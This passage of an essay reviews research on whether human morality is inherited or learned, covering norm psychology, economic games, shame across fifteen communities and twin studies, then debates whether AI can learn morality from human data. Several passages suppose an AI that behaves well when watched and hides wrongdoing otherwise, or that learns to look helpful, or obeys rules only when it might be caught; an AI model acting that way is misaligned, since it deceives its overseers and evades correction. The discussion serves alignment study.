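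If children in different places learn different norms in a similar way, the next question is what mental mechanisms they use. Sripada and Stich think these mechanisms are specialised. Their model has one inborn mechanism for acquiring norms and another for storing and carrying them out. Chudek and Henrich (2011) also think people have an evolved psychology for learning and conforming to norms.

Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues that the evidence does not require so much inherited equipment. Sripada and Stich point out that norms exist in every culture, matter a great deal, appear early in childhood and motivate people even when nobody will reward them. Heyes accepts all four observations and disputes what follows from them:

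- **Norms could be universal** because societies with similar problems and similar general abilities found roughly similar solutions.
- **Importance doesn't show that something is inborn.** Reading is important in many societies, but it is too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for it.
- **Children could learn norms early** if they hear enough about them. Parents reveal what they approve of in casual remarks and emotional reactions, often without meaning to teach anything.
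- **People can learn to enjoy following a norm.** Heyes imagines a Victorian child who stands up whenever an adult enters the room. At first the child does it for smiles and attention. After enough repetitions, standing up becomes pleasant in itself.

The last point matters most for the argument about AI because it offers a way to internalize a norm without a special mechanism to supply the motive. But it is easier to believe for standing up than for giving away food. Standing up takes almost no effort, while a person who gives away half of every meal loses food each time, and it is less obvious that pleasure learned from smiles in childhood would persist despite those losses. Heyes can reply that adults continue to receive approval for sharing, which may maintain the pleasure.

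Heyes also presents evidence against a dedicated mechanism. Children and adults often confuse what is common with what is right. In one experiment, children aged 4 to 13 heard that a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. They then disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some explained that it wasn't allowed. A mechanism built to detect rules of right and wrong should be less affected by how common something is. Brain studies provide similar evidence. When people learn that others disagree with their judgment of a face or a piece of music, the response involves brain areas that also process ordinary punishments, such as an electric shock.

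Neither finding settles whether people inherit a norm psychology. Someone who believes they do could reply that common behaviour is usually approved, so a mechanism that inferred approval from how common a behaviour is would often be right. Heyes thinks this reply needs evidence about the conditions in which people evolved. A specialised mechanism could also use the brain's general reward system.

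On Heyes's account, genetic evolution increased people's general ability to learn and remember, inclined them to attend to faces and voices, and made social rewards matter more to them. She calls such changes "Small Ordinary", in contrast to the "Big Special" mechanisms that her opponents propose. Children start with these traits, she argues, and then learn from other people how to reason about what is allowed or required. They also learn some of the emotions that make people follow and enforce norms, including guilt, shame and righteous indignation.

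| | Inherited norm psychology | Heyes's account |
|---|---|---|
| Which norms a person holds | Learned | Learned |
| Ability to recognise and reason about norms | Mostly inherited | Learned from other people, using general abilities |
| Motive to follow norms | Supplied by an inherited mechanism made for norms | Built up from general rewards, including approval |
| What children must inherit | Specialised mechanisms as well as general ones | General learning, attention to people and a liking for social rewards |

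Both accounts support some version of the machinery claim. A smile can teach a child to share only if the child likes being smiled at, and Yudkowsky would say that this liking is part of the machinery. But if Heyes is right, the machinery is much less specifically moral than Yudkowsky suggests, and a learner without an inborn sense of guilt might still acquire something like it. Moral development would then depend more on the right kind of upbringing, although the learner would still have to be able to respond to it.

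House's results do not settle the dispute. The similar development across six societies is what one would expect from an inherited norm psychology, as the title of the 2019 paper suggests. Yet by age seven, children in all six had probably received years of approval for doing what adults called right, so they could have learned to respond similarly. To tell the accounts apart, Heyes proposes comparing what children can do with what their surroundings could have taught them. Evidence that children understood norms before they had enough information to learn how would favour inheritance, while evidence that their understanding varied with how much people talked to them about norms would favour learning. The early responses in Berlin and Phoenix might reflect such learning, but nobody measured how much adults in each society had encouraged the children to follow norms.

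### Infants who watch helpers

Infants have had less time to learn, so moral preferences in infancy would be stronger evidence for inherited mechanisms. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported in 2007 that infants under a year old seemed to have such a preference. The infants watched a character try to climb a hill. In some scenes a second character pushed it up, and in others a third pushed it back down. When the infants could reach for either the second or third character, most chose the one that had helped.

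The finding became famous, but later attempts to repeat it had mixed results. ManyBabies 4, a joint project by dozens of laboratories, ran a standardised version of the hill experiment with many more infants, who chose the helper about as often as the hinderer. The preference may be absent at that age, or too weak for this task to reveal. The original result is now weak evidence that infants are born with a moral sense.

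Even if infants reliably preferred helpers, the source of that preference would still be uncertain. Heyes cites a study that did find infants more likely to approach a helper, but attributed this to the same brain processes that guide them towards or away from inanimate objects. Computer models of simple associative learning can also produce the preference.

Other research measures how long infants look at something, on the assumption that they look longer at what they don't expect. *Young Children's Development of Fairness Preference* describes experiments in which 19-month-olds looked longer when one puppet received both of two items than when each puppet received one. Fifteen-month-olds also seemed to expect equal shares. But infants may expect equal shares without approving of them, and an infant who had usually seen people hand things out equally might be surprised by anything else.

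*Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds* reports that children in a small-scale rural society helped others both when asked or signalled to and when the other person did not seem to know that help was needed. Helping at this age therefore occurs outside Western cities, though the study does not establish whether it is universal.

People could inherit moral machinery even if infants had no moral sense, because adaptations can develop late. Adult teeth, for example, come in years after birth, and nobody learns to grow them. A negative result with six-month-olds thus removes one piece of evidence for inherited moral machinery but doesn't disprove it.

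### What twins can and cannot show

Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in some trait than fraternal twins, and both kinds grow up in equally similar surroundings, then genetic differences probably affect that trait.

Researchers can use this to roughly estimate a trait's heritability, the share *h* of its variation that genetic differences account for. If the environment siblings share while growing up accounts for a share *c*, then in the simplest model the correlation is *h* + *c* between identical twins and *h*/2 + *c* between fraternal twins. The difference is *h*/2, so doubling it gives *h*. With invented correlations of 0.5 and 0.3, *h* would be 0.4 and *c* would be 0.1.

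Wallace and colleagues applied this method to the ultimatum game in 2007. They had Swedish twins play as responders and attributed a substantial part of the variation in which offers the twins refused to genetic differences, and much less to their shared family environment. Heritability concerns differences between people in one population, so the method can't show whether genes or culture set the standards of fairness those people have in common.

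In an imaginary village, the lowest offer a person will accept is 20 coins out of 100, plus or minus 5 coins because of genes and plus or minus another 5 because of personal experience. The four combinations give limits of 10, 20, 20 and 30 coins. If they are equally common, the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50. Genes alone would produce a variance of 25, so heritability is 50 percent.

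The 20 coins that everyone starts from did not affect that heritability calculation. Heritability would be 50 percent whether they came from an inherited dislike of being cheated or from a rule that every child in the village learns. If a neighbouring village taught its children to start from 40 instead, heritability would be 50 percent there too, even though the whole difference between the villages was learned. Likewise, a study of Swedish twins would not detect a norm that nearly all Swedes had learned.

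Heritability can also change while genes stay the same. If experience in the first village added or subtracted 15 coins instead of 5, the variance would rise to 250. Genes would still contribute 25, but heritability would fall to 10 percent.

A twin study cannot show whether a trait that all humans share is an adaptation. For example, genes build a hand with five fingers, but most people who have fewer lost them in accidents, so differences in the number of fingers are mostly not genetic. Yudkowsky's argument that complex machinery must be nearly universal implies that the machinery should vary little between people. The twin results are compatible with this, because people could inherit different settings of the same machinery. They are also compatible with Heyes's view, because people could inherit differences in how strongly they react to rewards in general.

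The field games also left large variation between members of the same society unexplained, and the twin results do bear on that. Genetic differences may account for some of it among responders, and perhaps among proposers too, even if people learn the local idea of a fair share from their neighbours.

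## Comparisons of moral emotions and moral rules across societies

Economic games measure what people do with money, but Yudkowsky's argument was mainly about what they feel. People in two villages could share very different amounts and still have the same emotions, if those in each village had learned to be ashamed of different things. Researchers have looked for shared emotions by asking people in many societies how they would feel in various situations, and for shared rules by searching what anthropologists wrote about those societies.

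### Shame in fifteen communities

Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame*, tested the theory that shame works as a forecast of other people's disapproval. Ancestral humans needed help from others when they were ill or hungry, and someone who lost the group's good opinion might lose that help. On this theory, the worse other people would think of you for doing something, the more ashamed you feel at the thought of doing it.

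*The evolution of shame and its display* adds that the forecast accounts for the chance of discovery. Suppose a man could steal a hen worth 10 to him, but would lose help worth 40 if his neighbours found out. If the chance of discovery is one in two, he loses 20 on average, and a well-tuned sense of shame should stop him. If it is one in ten, he loses only 4 on average, and shame should not stop him.

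Sznycer's team questioned 899 people in 15 small communities, including Shuar forager-gardeners in Ecuador, nomadic herders in Mongolia and fishing communities in Japan. Everyone rated the same 12 short descriptions, such as stealing from members of the community or being lazy. Some people, chosen at random, rated how negatively they would view somebody like that. The rest rated how much shame they would feel if the description were true of them, so nobody could make their own answers to the two questions match.

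In all 15 communities, people reported more shame over things their neighbours viewed more negatively. The correlation averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match, and was never below 0.69. In an earlier study in the United States, India and Israel, shame followed other people's opinions in this way, but sadness and anxiety did not.

In their appendix, Sznycer and colleagues give the following averages on a scale from 1 to 4. The averages come from a farming community in Enugu, Nigeria, and from Le Morne, a coastal community in Mauritius.

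| Description | Enugu: others' disapproval | Enugu: shame | Le Morne: others' disapproval | Le Morne: shame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steals from the community | 3.90 | 3.85 | 3.20 | 3.25 |
| Breaks promises | 3.65 | 3.78 | 2.45 | 2.38 |
| Is stingy | 3.68 | 3.75 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Is ugly | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.40 | 1.73 |

Being stingy is almost as shameful as theft in Enugu, but people in Le Morne hardly mind it. In both places, shame matches the neighbours' disapproval. Part of the gap may come from how people use a rating scale, since people in Enugu gave higher ratings to nearly everything. But stinginess also ranked differently, drawing the second-strongest disapproval of the 12 descriptions in Enugu and only the sixth-strongest in Le Morne. Someone who moved from Le Morne to Enugu would already be capable of shame, but to fit in they would have to learn to feel it about stinginess.

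People's shame does not always match their neighbours' disapproval so closely. In Chalkidiki, Greece, people said they would feel very ashamed if they could not produce enough food (3.33), although their neighbours would barely think less of them (1.97). They may have misjudged their neighbours, or been ashamed of not meeting their own standards.

People may also share a feeling but direct it at different targets. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that adults condemned a wrong less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority had approved of it. So two people equally capable of indignation could react very differently to the same theft, depending on where they live and what their leaders say about it.

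### Is shame an adaptation?

Sznycer and colleagues think natural selection produced the match between shame and other people's disapproval. But on Heyes's account, in which people learn shame from others, they would learn it from the same neighbours who judge them, so both accounts predict a close match within each community.

The comparison between communities is better evidence. People's shame in one community also correlated with disapproval in the other 14, at 0.69 on average. Communities that were close together, or had similar languages or religions, did not resemble one another more than the rest did, so Sznycer's team doubt that the similarities spread by contact. Their check would miss an influence that reached every community about equally, such as police and schools that treat theft as wrong. People in different communities could also have come to dislike thieves independently,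 because theft harms people everywhere.

The figure of 0.69 also depends on the descriptions used. The researchers chose concerns they expected to be universal and described them abstractly, writing "he is lazy" rather than "he fishes only once a week". They acknowledge that more local examples would have produced lower correlations between communities. *Invariances in the architecture of pride across small-scale societies* (2018) reports that a companion study of pride found a correlation of 0.66 within communities but only 0.29 between them.

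A high correlation is also easier to get when the descriptions range from theft to ugliness. Leroux, Hétu and Sznycer (2023), in *The Shame System Operates With High Precision*, therefore asked people in the United States and India about similarly disgraceful events, and concluded that the shame system is highly precise. This answers the objection for two large countries, but not for small communities.

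Even if shame is an adaptation, it is very different from sympathy. Several of the descriptions, such as being sickly, involve no wrongdoing. On Sznycer's theory, shame protects the person who feels it and, among other things, motivates them to hide damaging information. An AI with only this emotion would have a reason to behave well in front of people and to cover up what it did when they weren't looking.

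### Seven rules in sixty societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested whether people everywhere regard seven kinds of cooperative behaviour as good. They predicted that people would, because they think morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation. They used an archive of ethnographies, the accounts anthropologists write of the peoples they study, and collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics in 60 societies. They then recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad.

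"Is It Good to Cooperate?" (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) reports 962 moral judgments of cooperative behaviour in ethnographic records from 60 societies. All but one were favourable. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia. According to one anthropologist, they admired open stealing because it showed that a man wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk describe respect for property as good.

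| Behaviour | Societies with evidence that it is good | Some of what counted |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | Not stealing, "from your group at least" |
| Helping family | 47 | Caring for a frail relative, avenging a relative's death |
| Helping the group | 44 | Working together, going to war for the group |
| Reciprocating | 43 | Returning favours, taking revenge, forgiving people who apologise |
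| Respecting superiors | 35 | Obedience, proper forms of address |
| Bravery | 32 | Withstanding pain, risking oneself for others |
| Fairness | 9 | Dividing things equally or according to contribution |

The 51 societies with no recorded norm of fairness may still have one that anthropologists just didn't mention. Curry's team found evidence of more of the seven behaviours in societies with more paragraphs in the archive. The study does show that none of the 60 societies is known to regard any of these behaviours as generally bad.

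That agreement is less impressive for the broader categories, which can include conflicting rules. A society that demands revenge for an insult and one that demands forgiveness after an apology would both count as valuing reciprocity. Or suppose two farmers raise 100 baskets of grain, and one works three days for every day the other works. Dividing the grain equally gives each farmer 50 baskets, while dividing it by work gives them 75 and 25. Either rule would count as fairness, so the farmers could agree that people should be fair and still disagree about who gets 25 of the baskets. The Derung villages that divided harvests by household and those that divided them by worker would look the same in this study.

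Other researchers do separate the two rules. Moral foundations theory sorts morality into a few basic domains, and *Separate and unequal* describes a current version in which treating people equally and rewarding them in proportion to what they contribute are different domains. People in the same society can also disagree about which rule applies. In a comment published with Curry's study, the psychologists Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who did more thought it fairer to divide the earnings by work, and the other thought an equal split was fairer.

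Curry and colleagues didn't measure how strongly people held each value or which value people put first when two conflicted. They had the impression that societies ranked the same values differently, with family coming before the group in some places and after it in others. Much moral disagreement could be about how to rank these values.

### How far to trust the coding

Fairness was also the hardest category to code. Two authors coded all the paragraphs, and a third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 they had found relevant. The two sets of codes for fairness matched in 1,241 of those paragraphs, or 87 percent, but in 1,219 of these fairness was coded as absent. It was coded as present in both sets for 22 paragraphs and in only one set for 185.

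If fairness is rare in the paragraphs, two coders will agree on most of them even by guessing. Here, the coders agreed on 87 percent of paragraphs, but chance alone would produce agreement on about 85 percent. The kappa statistic divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.87 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85), or 0.14 with unrounded figures. Perfect agreement would be 1. The third coder had counted sharing in general, while the authors wanted cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute. After they discussed this, 17 paragraphs remained. The evidence is therefore thinnest for fairness, the norm that the ultimatum game comes closest to measuring.

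Archives like this one have other weaknesses. *Gods are watching and so what?* lists missing information, unrepresentative samples of societies and outdated categories. The anthropologists' vocabulary may also matter, because Curry's coders could count a mere mention of "family loyalty" as approval, and calling something loyalty in English already implies some approval. Still, a people who thought it wrong to help their families would have been so remarkable that an anthropologist who met them would probably have written about it.

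The psychologist Paul Bloom, another commentator, objects that Curry's theory leaves out much of morality, including rules about sex and the treatment of the dead. He also points out that it makes no specific claims about what people inherit and what they learn. Curry's team reply that their theory predicts inborn moral mechanisms only if one also assumes that some of the machinery is innate. The survey doesn't test that assumption, since people who face the same problems could have invented similar rules.

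### Accidents and intentions

In Western countries, people blame a man who punches someone more than a man who trips and knocks someone over. Many psychologists believed that people everywhere consider intentions when they judge others. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested this with 322 people in ten societies. Eight of the societies were small-scale, and the other participants came from Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa.

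Each participant heard four short stories, in which someone hit another person, poisoned a well, took someone's bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the character acted deliberately or had a motive for the act. In others the character acted by accident or had a reason to avoid the act. Participants then rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the character's reputation.

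Overall, intent multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by five. If half the listeners would call an accidental act bad, about 83 percent would call the same act bad if it were deliberate. Intent multiplied the odds by 20 for theft but by only 1.5 for the food taboo, and that smaller increase could be due to chance.

Intent made the most difference to moral judgments in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji, though with about 32 people per society, the study could have missed a modest effect in either place. Still, the effect of intent varied widely across the ten societies, and Barrett's team suggest that the Western pattern may be a fairly recent product of culture.

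People who disregard intentions may still understand them. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, studied responses to incest in Madagascar, where people expect catastrophe to follow even if the couple did not know they were related. The whole community must then repair the damage. Yet Malagasy people understand the role of intention in other kinds of wrongdoing and, when asked to reason about it, in incest too. They seem to think separately about who is to blame and what incest would do to their society.

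Westerners also ignore intentions at times, as when a driver who misread a sign still gets a parking ticket. On Yasawa, people may do so because of a norm. Anthropologists report that people in that part of the Pacific disapprove of speculating about other people's reasons. If this norm is the cause, Yasawans can infer intentions as well as anyone else but have learned not to when passing judgment. Culture would then shape how people judge, as well as what they judge to be wrong.

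### Is morality itself innate?

Moral nativism is the view that morality is innate. Rex and Abrantes (2016), in *Moral Nativism*, distinguish two versions. In one, people inherit a universal moral grammar, a set of unconscious principles like those that some linguists think underlie all languages. In the other, they inherit a tendency to moralise certain kinds of behaviour.

John Mikhail, a legal scholar, defends the first version. His best evidence is that people make confident moral distinctions that nobody seems to have taught them. In one example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Many people would divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, but would not push a man into its path to stop it, although either action would kill one person and save five. They often cannot explain the difference, much as speakers of a language follow rules they cannot state.

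If these judgments came from a universal grammar, they should be similar everywhere. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that people in a horticultural population in Nicaragua were very willing to accept sacrificing one person to save several, which counts against a universal refusal to make such sacrifices. Mikhail could still be right if the Nicaraguans minded pushing the man more than diverting the trolley, because the grammar is meant to explain that difference.

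The refusal to push may also have a source other than an inborn grammar. Smith and Kurzban use it against Curry, arguing that a morality designed for cooperation would save the five. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) explains rigid rules by a trade-off between efficiency and robustness. For example, a strict rule against killing will sometimes lead to more deaths, but it gives people fewer chances to talk themselves into an exception. If rigid rules do serve cooperation in some such way, societies might have arrived at them without an inborn grammar.

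The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph think people are born ready to respond to a few kinds of situation, such as suffering, cheating and disloyalty, and that each culture teaches its own examples of them. This would explain why similar themes turn up in unrelated societies while the details differ. Similarly, laboratory monkeys that watch other monkeys react with fear learn to fear snakes much more readily than flowers, so a response that has to be learned can still have an inherited bias.

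The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, replies that recurring moral themes are weak evidence that morality is innate. Most cultures also have fire, clothing and weapons, and nobody thinks these are innate. Prinz says a nativist must show that moral universals exist, that no other explanation of them is plausible, and that the mechanisms behind them are specific to morality. By his strict standard, a starling's ability to copy other birds' songs is innate, even though the songs are not, because the ability evolved for learning songs. A pigeon can learn to play a toy piano, but it does so with a general ability to learn from rewards. Prinz thinks morality is more like the pigeon's piano playing, a by-product of capacities that evolved for other purposes.

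A ban on harming people is the most obvious candidate for a universal moral rule, but Prinz points out that war, torture and beatings are widespread. He adds that among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy became a man by taking the head of an innocent person from the next village. A nativist can reply that people everywhere avoid harming others unless they have an overriding reason. Prinz thinks this claim is empty, because if any reason can count as overriding, the same could be said of any activity.

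Prinz goes too far there. People usually feel they have to justify hurting someone, but not going for a walk. A rule can have many exceptions and still determine who has to explain themselves. But Prinz can fairly reply that people would learn to expect such explanations from living together, whatever they had inherited.

The philosophers Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon take an intermediate position. They accept that people may have evolved to think in terms of norms, but doubt that specifically moral norms evolved too. Curry quotes their complaint that nobody had shown norms fitting a rich definition of "moral" to exist in numerous cultures. His survey partly answers this complaint, but his coders counted any behaviour described in a text as good, right or a duty, which is not a very rich definition.

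Prinz comes closest to Yudkowsky's subject when he discusses sympathy. He accepts that most people find it unpleasant to see others suffer, but suggests that another person's distress may upset us the way a snake does, as a sign of danger nearby. That would explain why people flinch, but it doesn't easily explain why they approach someone who is crying, or why they still feel bad once they know there is no danger.

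This suggestion is only part of Prinz's account. He also thinks that people are naturally sociable, form attachments and may be biologically prone to care about one another, and that rules against harm develop from these tendencies. In his view, a person has moral norms only if they have emotions such as guilt and anger. As evidence, he cites psychopaths, who lack much of the normal range of negative emotion. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley wrote that when they talk about morality they "say the words, but they cannot understand". Prinz also cites a study in which psychopaths failed to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, though later tests have cast doubt on that result.

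If Prinz is right, Yudkowsky was wrong to look for mechanisms that evolved to make people moral. But even then, a learner that started without the emotions and attachments Prinz describes could not be relied on to acquire them from any upbringing.

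## Arguments over whether AI can learn morality from human data

A language model has no parents, but its training data include a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong. Someone who hopes to get a moral AI this way needs four claims to be true:

1. Human data record moral norms.
2. Training can extract those norms from the data.
3. Training can make the norms guide what the system does.
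4. The norms continue to guide it in new situations and as its abilities grow.

The evidence from economic games and from children mostly supports the claim that data record norms. If people learn the local idea of a fair share from one another, they do so through words and actions, which data can capture. The evidence also gives some support to the claim that a learner can extract norms from words, since children shared more after an adult on video told them that sharing was right. But those learners were all human, and they already wanted approval or had some other reason to care about what they were told. The studies can't show whether another kind of learner would act on what it heard, or keep doing so as it became more powerful.

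Human data would record moral norms even if every society had the same ones. People write about hunger and pain, which nobody learns from other people, and they would also write extensively about a morality fixed entirely by genes. Variation between societies mainly makes morality harder to learn from the data, because the data contain many moralities.

### Which norms would a model learn?

Suppose an archive holds 100 accounts of how villagers divided a harvest. Some villages divide it by household (60 accounts) and others by worker (40 accounts), as among the Derung. Given only the words "they divided the harvest by", a model will predict best if it gives "household" a probability of 60 percent. If the account has already named a village that divides by household, that probability should be nearly 100 percent. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to learn which people follow which rule.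 An anthropologist can likewise know both rules without feeling bound by either.

A child has an easier task than a model, because she grows up in one village and tends to copy what most people there do. A model has no such community, so developers have to choose its norms in post-training, through the examples they write and the people they ask to rate its answers. Some choices would offend hardly anyone, since ethnographers have recorded wide approval of helping relatives and returning favours. But developers would still have to decide what the model should advise when a manager's nephew and a better-qualified stranger apply for the same job.

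The written record is also lopsided. Peoples who don't write appear in it mainly through outsiders' accounts. Norms that people teach by example may leave little text. BaYaka adults, for instance, mostly remembered learning to share by watching.

Human writing also contains a lot of cruelty, in propaganda, threats and boasts, and pretraining teaches a model to predict those passages. Removing them all might not help, because a model that had never encountered cruelty might fail to recognise it. Much of what people write about cruelty condemns it, but pretraining rewards accurate prediction whether a passage condemns cruelty or boasts about it.

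### Specifying values and caring about them

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used to stress how hard it is to say what people want. In one of his examples, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out. The wish left out her health and many other things the person valued.

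The researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made this problem look easier. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), he distinguishes three things a system might do. It might understand human values, in the sense that it contains the information somewhere. It might let people look up whether an outcome is good, with about the accuracy of an ordinary person. Or it might care about good outcomes and try to bring them about. Barnett claims that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, came close to the second. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. He does not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AIs to misunderstand them.

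Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgments well. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because something complicated has to get into the AI's preferences. Getting it into the AI's predictions, he said, helps only as much as smoother ball bearings help someone build a perpetual-motion machine. This comparison overstates his argument, because perpetual motion is known to be impossible and nobody has shown that it is impossible to give an AI good preferences.

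Another critic said that a program could also phone a random stranger and ask what was good, and that nobody thinks this would solve the problem. Barnett's defenders answered that the stranger would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas a language model's knowledge of values could be part of the system making the decision.

A more technical objection is that better knowledge of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including bad ones. Suppose training favours goals with short descriptions, so that each extra bit halves a goal's chances. As an invented example, say a good goal takes 40 bits to describe, and a bad goal that would score just as well in training takes 30. The bad goal is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. If better knowledge cuts 20 bits from each description, the bad goal is still 1,024 times as likely, because the gap is still 10 bits. Nobody knows whether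 bad goals have shorter descriptions than good ones, or how strongly training favours short descriptions.

Barnett's argument about extracting norms from data is persuasive, and it weakens the older worry that somebody would have to write down what niceness requires in every situation. He leaves open how to make an AI care about those norms.

### From knowing a norm to wanting to follow it

The blogger Scott Alexander put that question to Yudkowsky in a dialogue. Most children whose parents punish them for stealing develop some real aversion to stealing, Alexander said, so why would an AI learn only not to get caught? Yudkowsky again used his example of an animal that grows thicker fur in the cold, this time applying it to systems that learn. He said human children come with a "prespecified parts list", and a good upbringing assembles a morality from those parts. In his view, evolution built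 in an internal language that could express a person's morality as well as other moralities. This is a version of the machinery claim, and it leaves room for norms to differ between societies.

Alexander suggested that a child could internalize a norm without any special mechanism. A five-year-old considers two rules, "never steal" and "don't steal if you'll get caught", but he is a poor judge of when he will get caught. Suppose he takes ten cookies, each time sure that nobody will notice, and his parents find out about nine of them. The second rule rarely keeps him out of trouble, so he settles on never stealing. He then stops experimenting and never discovers that he has become better at hiding things. If people become honest this way, an AI might too, as long as developers train it while it is still bad at fooling them. If it could already tell when anyone was checking, the second rule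 would work well for it.

Yudkowsky answered that the Soviets had tried to shape people by reward and punishment and had failed. For the reasons given earlier, this is weak evidence. He also cited the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. Four cards show 3, 8, red and brown, and the player must decide which to turn over to test whether every card with an even number has a red back. The answer is the 8 and the brown card, and most people get it wrong. They do much better when each card stands for a drinker and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18. Yudkowsky said the usual explanation is that humans have built-in cheater detectors.

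Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought people did better because the drinking rule already made sense to them. He guessed they would do as well with a rule about keeping one's hand off a hot stove, which doesn't involve cheating. Another commenter tested text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI language model, on both the standard puzzle and the stove version. It failed the standard puzzle in all ten attempts and solved the stove version in nine out of ten. Twenty attempts by one model can't show how human minds work, and the model may have copied the pattern from human writing. Still, it had no inherited cheater detector and did better on a rule that had nothing to do with cheating.

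### How much can genes specify?

In the same dialogue, Yudkowsky estimated how much information genes could carry about the brain. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, each of which can take four forms and so holds two bits, for a total of 750 megabytes. He supposed that 90 percent of it does nothing and that a tenth of the rest wires the brain, which leaves 7.5 megabytes. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. At only one bit each, they would hold 12.5 million megabytes, more than a million times as much. Most of the detail in an adult brain must therefore come from growth and learning.

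In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that genes face a further limit, because they can't directly detect the concepts people learn. Developers who want an AI to value trees can't predict where in its network a concept of trees will develop during training or what form it will take, so they can't write code beforehand that finds the concept and attaches a reward to it. Turner thinks the genome is in the same position. People learn the concept of death, and it probably doesn't form at a predictable place in the brain, so genes can't contain a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. They also couldn't directly detect that someone is thinking about their family or suspects a scam.

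Genes can wire up responses to the senses because sensory nerves, such as those from the eye, arrive in predictable places. Turner accepts that an inherited circuit might respond to cute faces by triggering a reward. Concepts might also form in similar places in most people, but he points out that brains develop quite differently in people born blind. An inherited circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would not connect to that concept in blind people, yet they care about others.

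Turner concludes that at least one of three things must be true: the problem of finding learned concepts is solvable and the genome solved it, the genome solved it in a way that AI developers can't copy, or genes don't directly reach most of the concepts that matter. He argues for the third, which would be encouraging for AI developers because it would mean that people come to care about each other through fairly simple inherited mechanisms, even though nothing in their genes can identify when they are thinking of another person.

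A critical reviewer replied that evolution built control circuits long before the cortex, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting the bodily signals those circuits produce. A learned idea can therefore become tied to an old response wherever in the cortex it forms. For example, the thought of a dangerous-looking man with a weapon sets off old fear responses. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this more, but asked for evidence that it extends to abstract concepts. Another commenter suggested that genes could in effect carry a few compressed examples of a thing and find the brain cells that responded most strongly to them.

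Turner puts the chance that genes can access several interesting mental events at about 3 percent, which seems too confident because possible workarounds are easy to think of. But if he is right, his argument counts against Sripada and Stich, who propose an inborn mechanism that has to detect that a norm exists. It fits better with Heyes's view that children inherit no specialised mechanism for norms.

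### Shards and social drives

Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student, proposed shard theory to explain how simple rewards could produce human values. In this theory, a value is an influence on decisions, formed by past rewards and activated by certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers a person's reward system, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke or to see the friend. After many such moments, the person values the friendship, even though their genes, which may have supplied the response to smiles, contained nothing about this friend.

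Shard theory focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common (interview, Filan and Pope 2023). Pope wrote in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that human value formation is "not that complex". If so, developers might produce something like it in an AI without rerunning evolution.

However, a reward strengthens whatever led to it, which might be a tendency to look helpful rather than to help. Shard theory gives a reason to think that a learner can come to value something other than the reward, as Heyes's Victorian child came to enjoy standing up for adults. But developers can't use the theory to predict which value will form.

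The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used behaviour genetics to argue against shard theory in *The heritability of human values* (2022). But as with the Swedish twins, heritable differences are consistent with several explanations. For example, genes might make one child enjoy smiles more than another does, and the two would then form different values by the same process.

Byrnes agrees with Turner and Pope that genes supply rewards and that learning accounts for much of the rest, but he puts more weight on the rewards. He guesses that a description of the inherited reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for a description of everything an adult likes. Children carry these circuits in their heads, so parents control only some of the inputs to those circuits. A child who enjoys defying his parents may get a small reward from every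 defiant thought, perhaps hundreds of times a day, while his parents can withhold dessert only now and then.

AI developers write the rewards themselves, which gives them more control than parents have. But babies are born with social drives, and developers would have to find a substitute for them. A commenter on *Nature less than nurture for AIs* illustrated this with a rock that just sits there even when it is raised in a loving family. A learner learns nothing from family life until something turns events into rewards or penalties.

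Byrnes also doubts that childhood lessons usually last on their own. He thinks people keep learning what satisfies their inner drives, first around their parents, then around friends, and later as adults. On this view, an honest adult stays honest partly because honesty still feels rewarding. An AI that kept learning after its developers stopped rewarding honesty might gradually lose the norm.

### Does training supply the machinery or imitate it?

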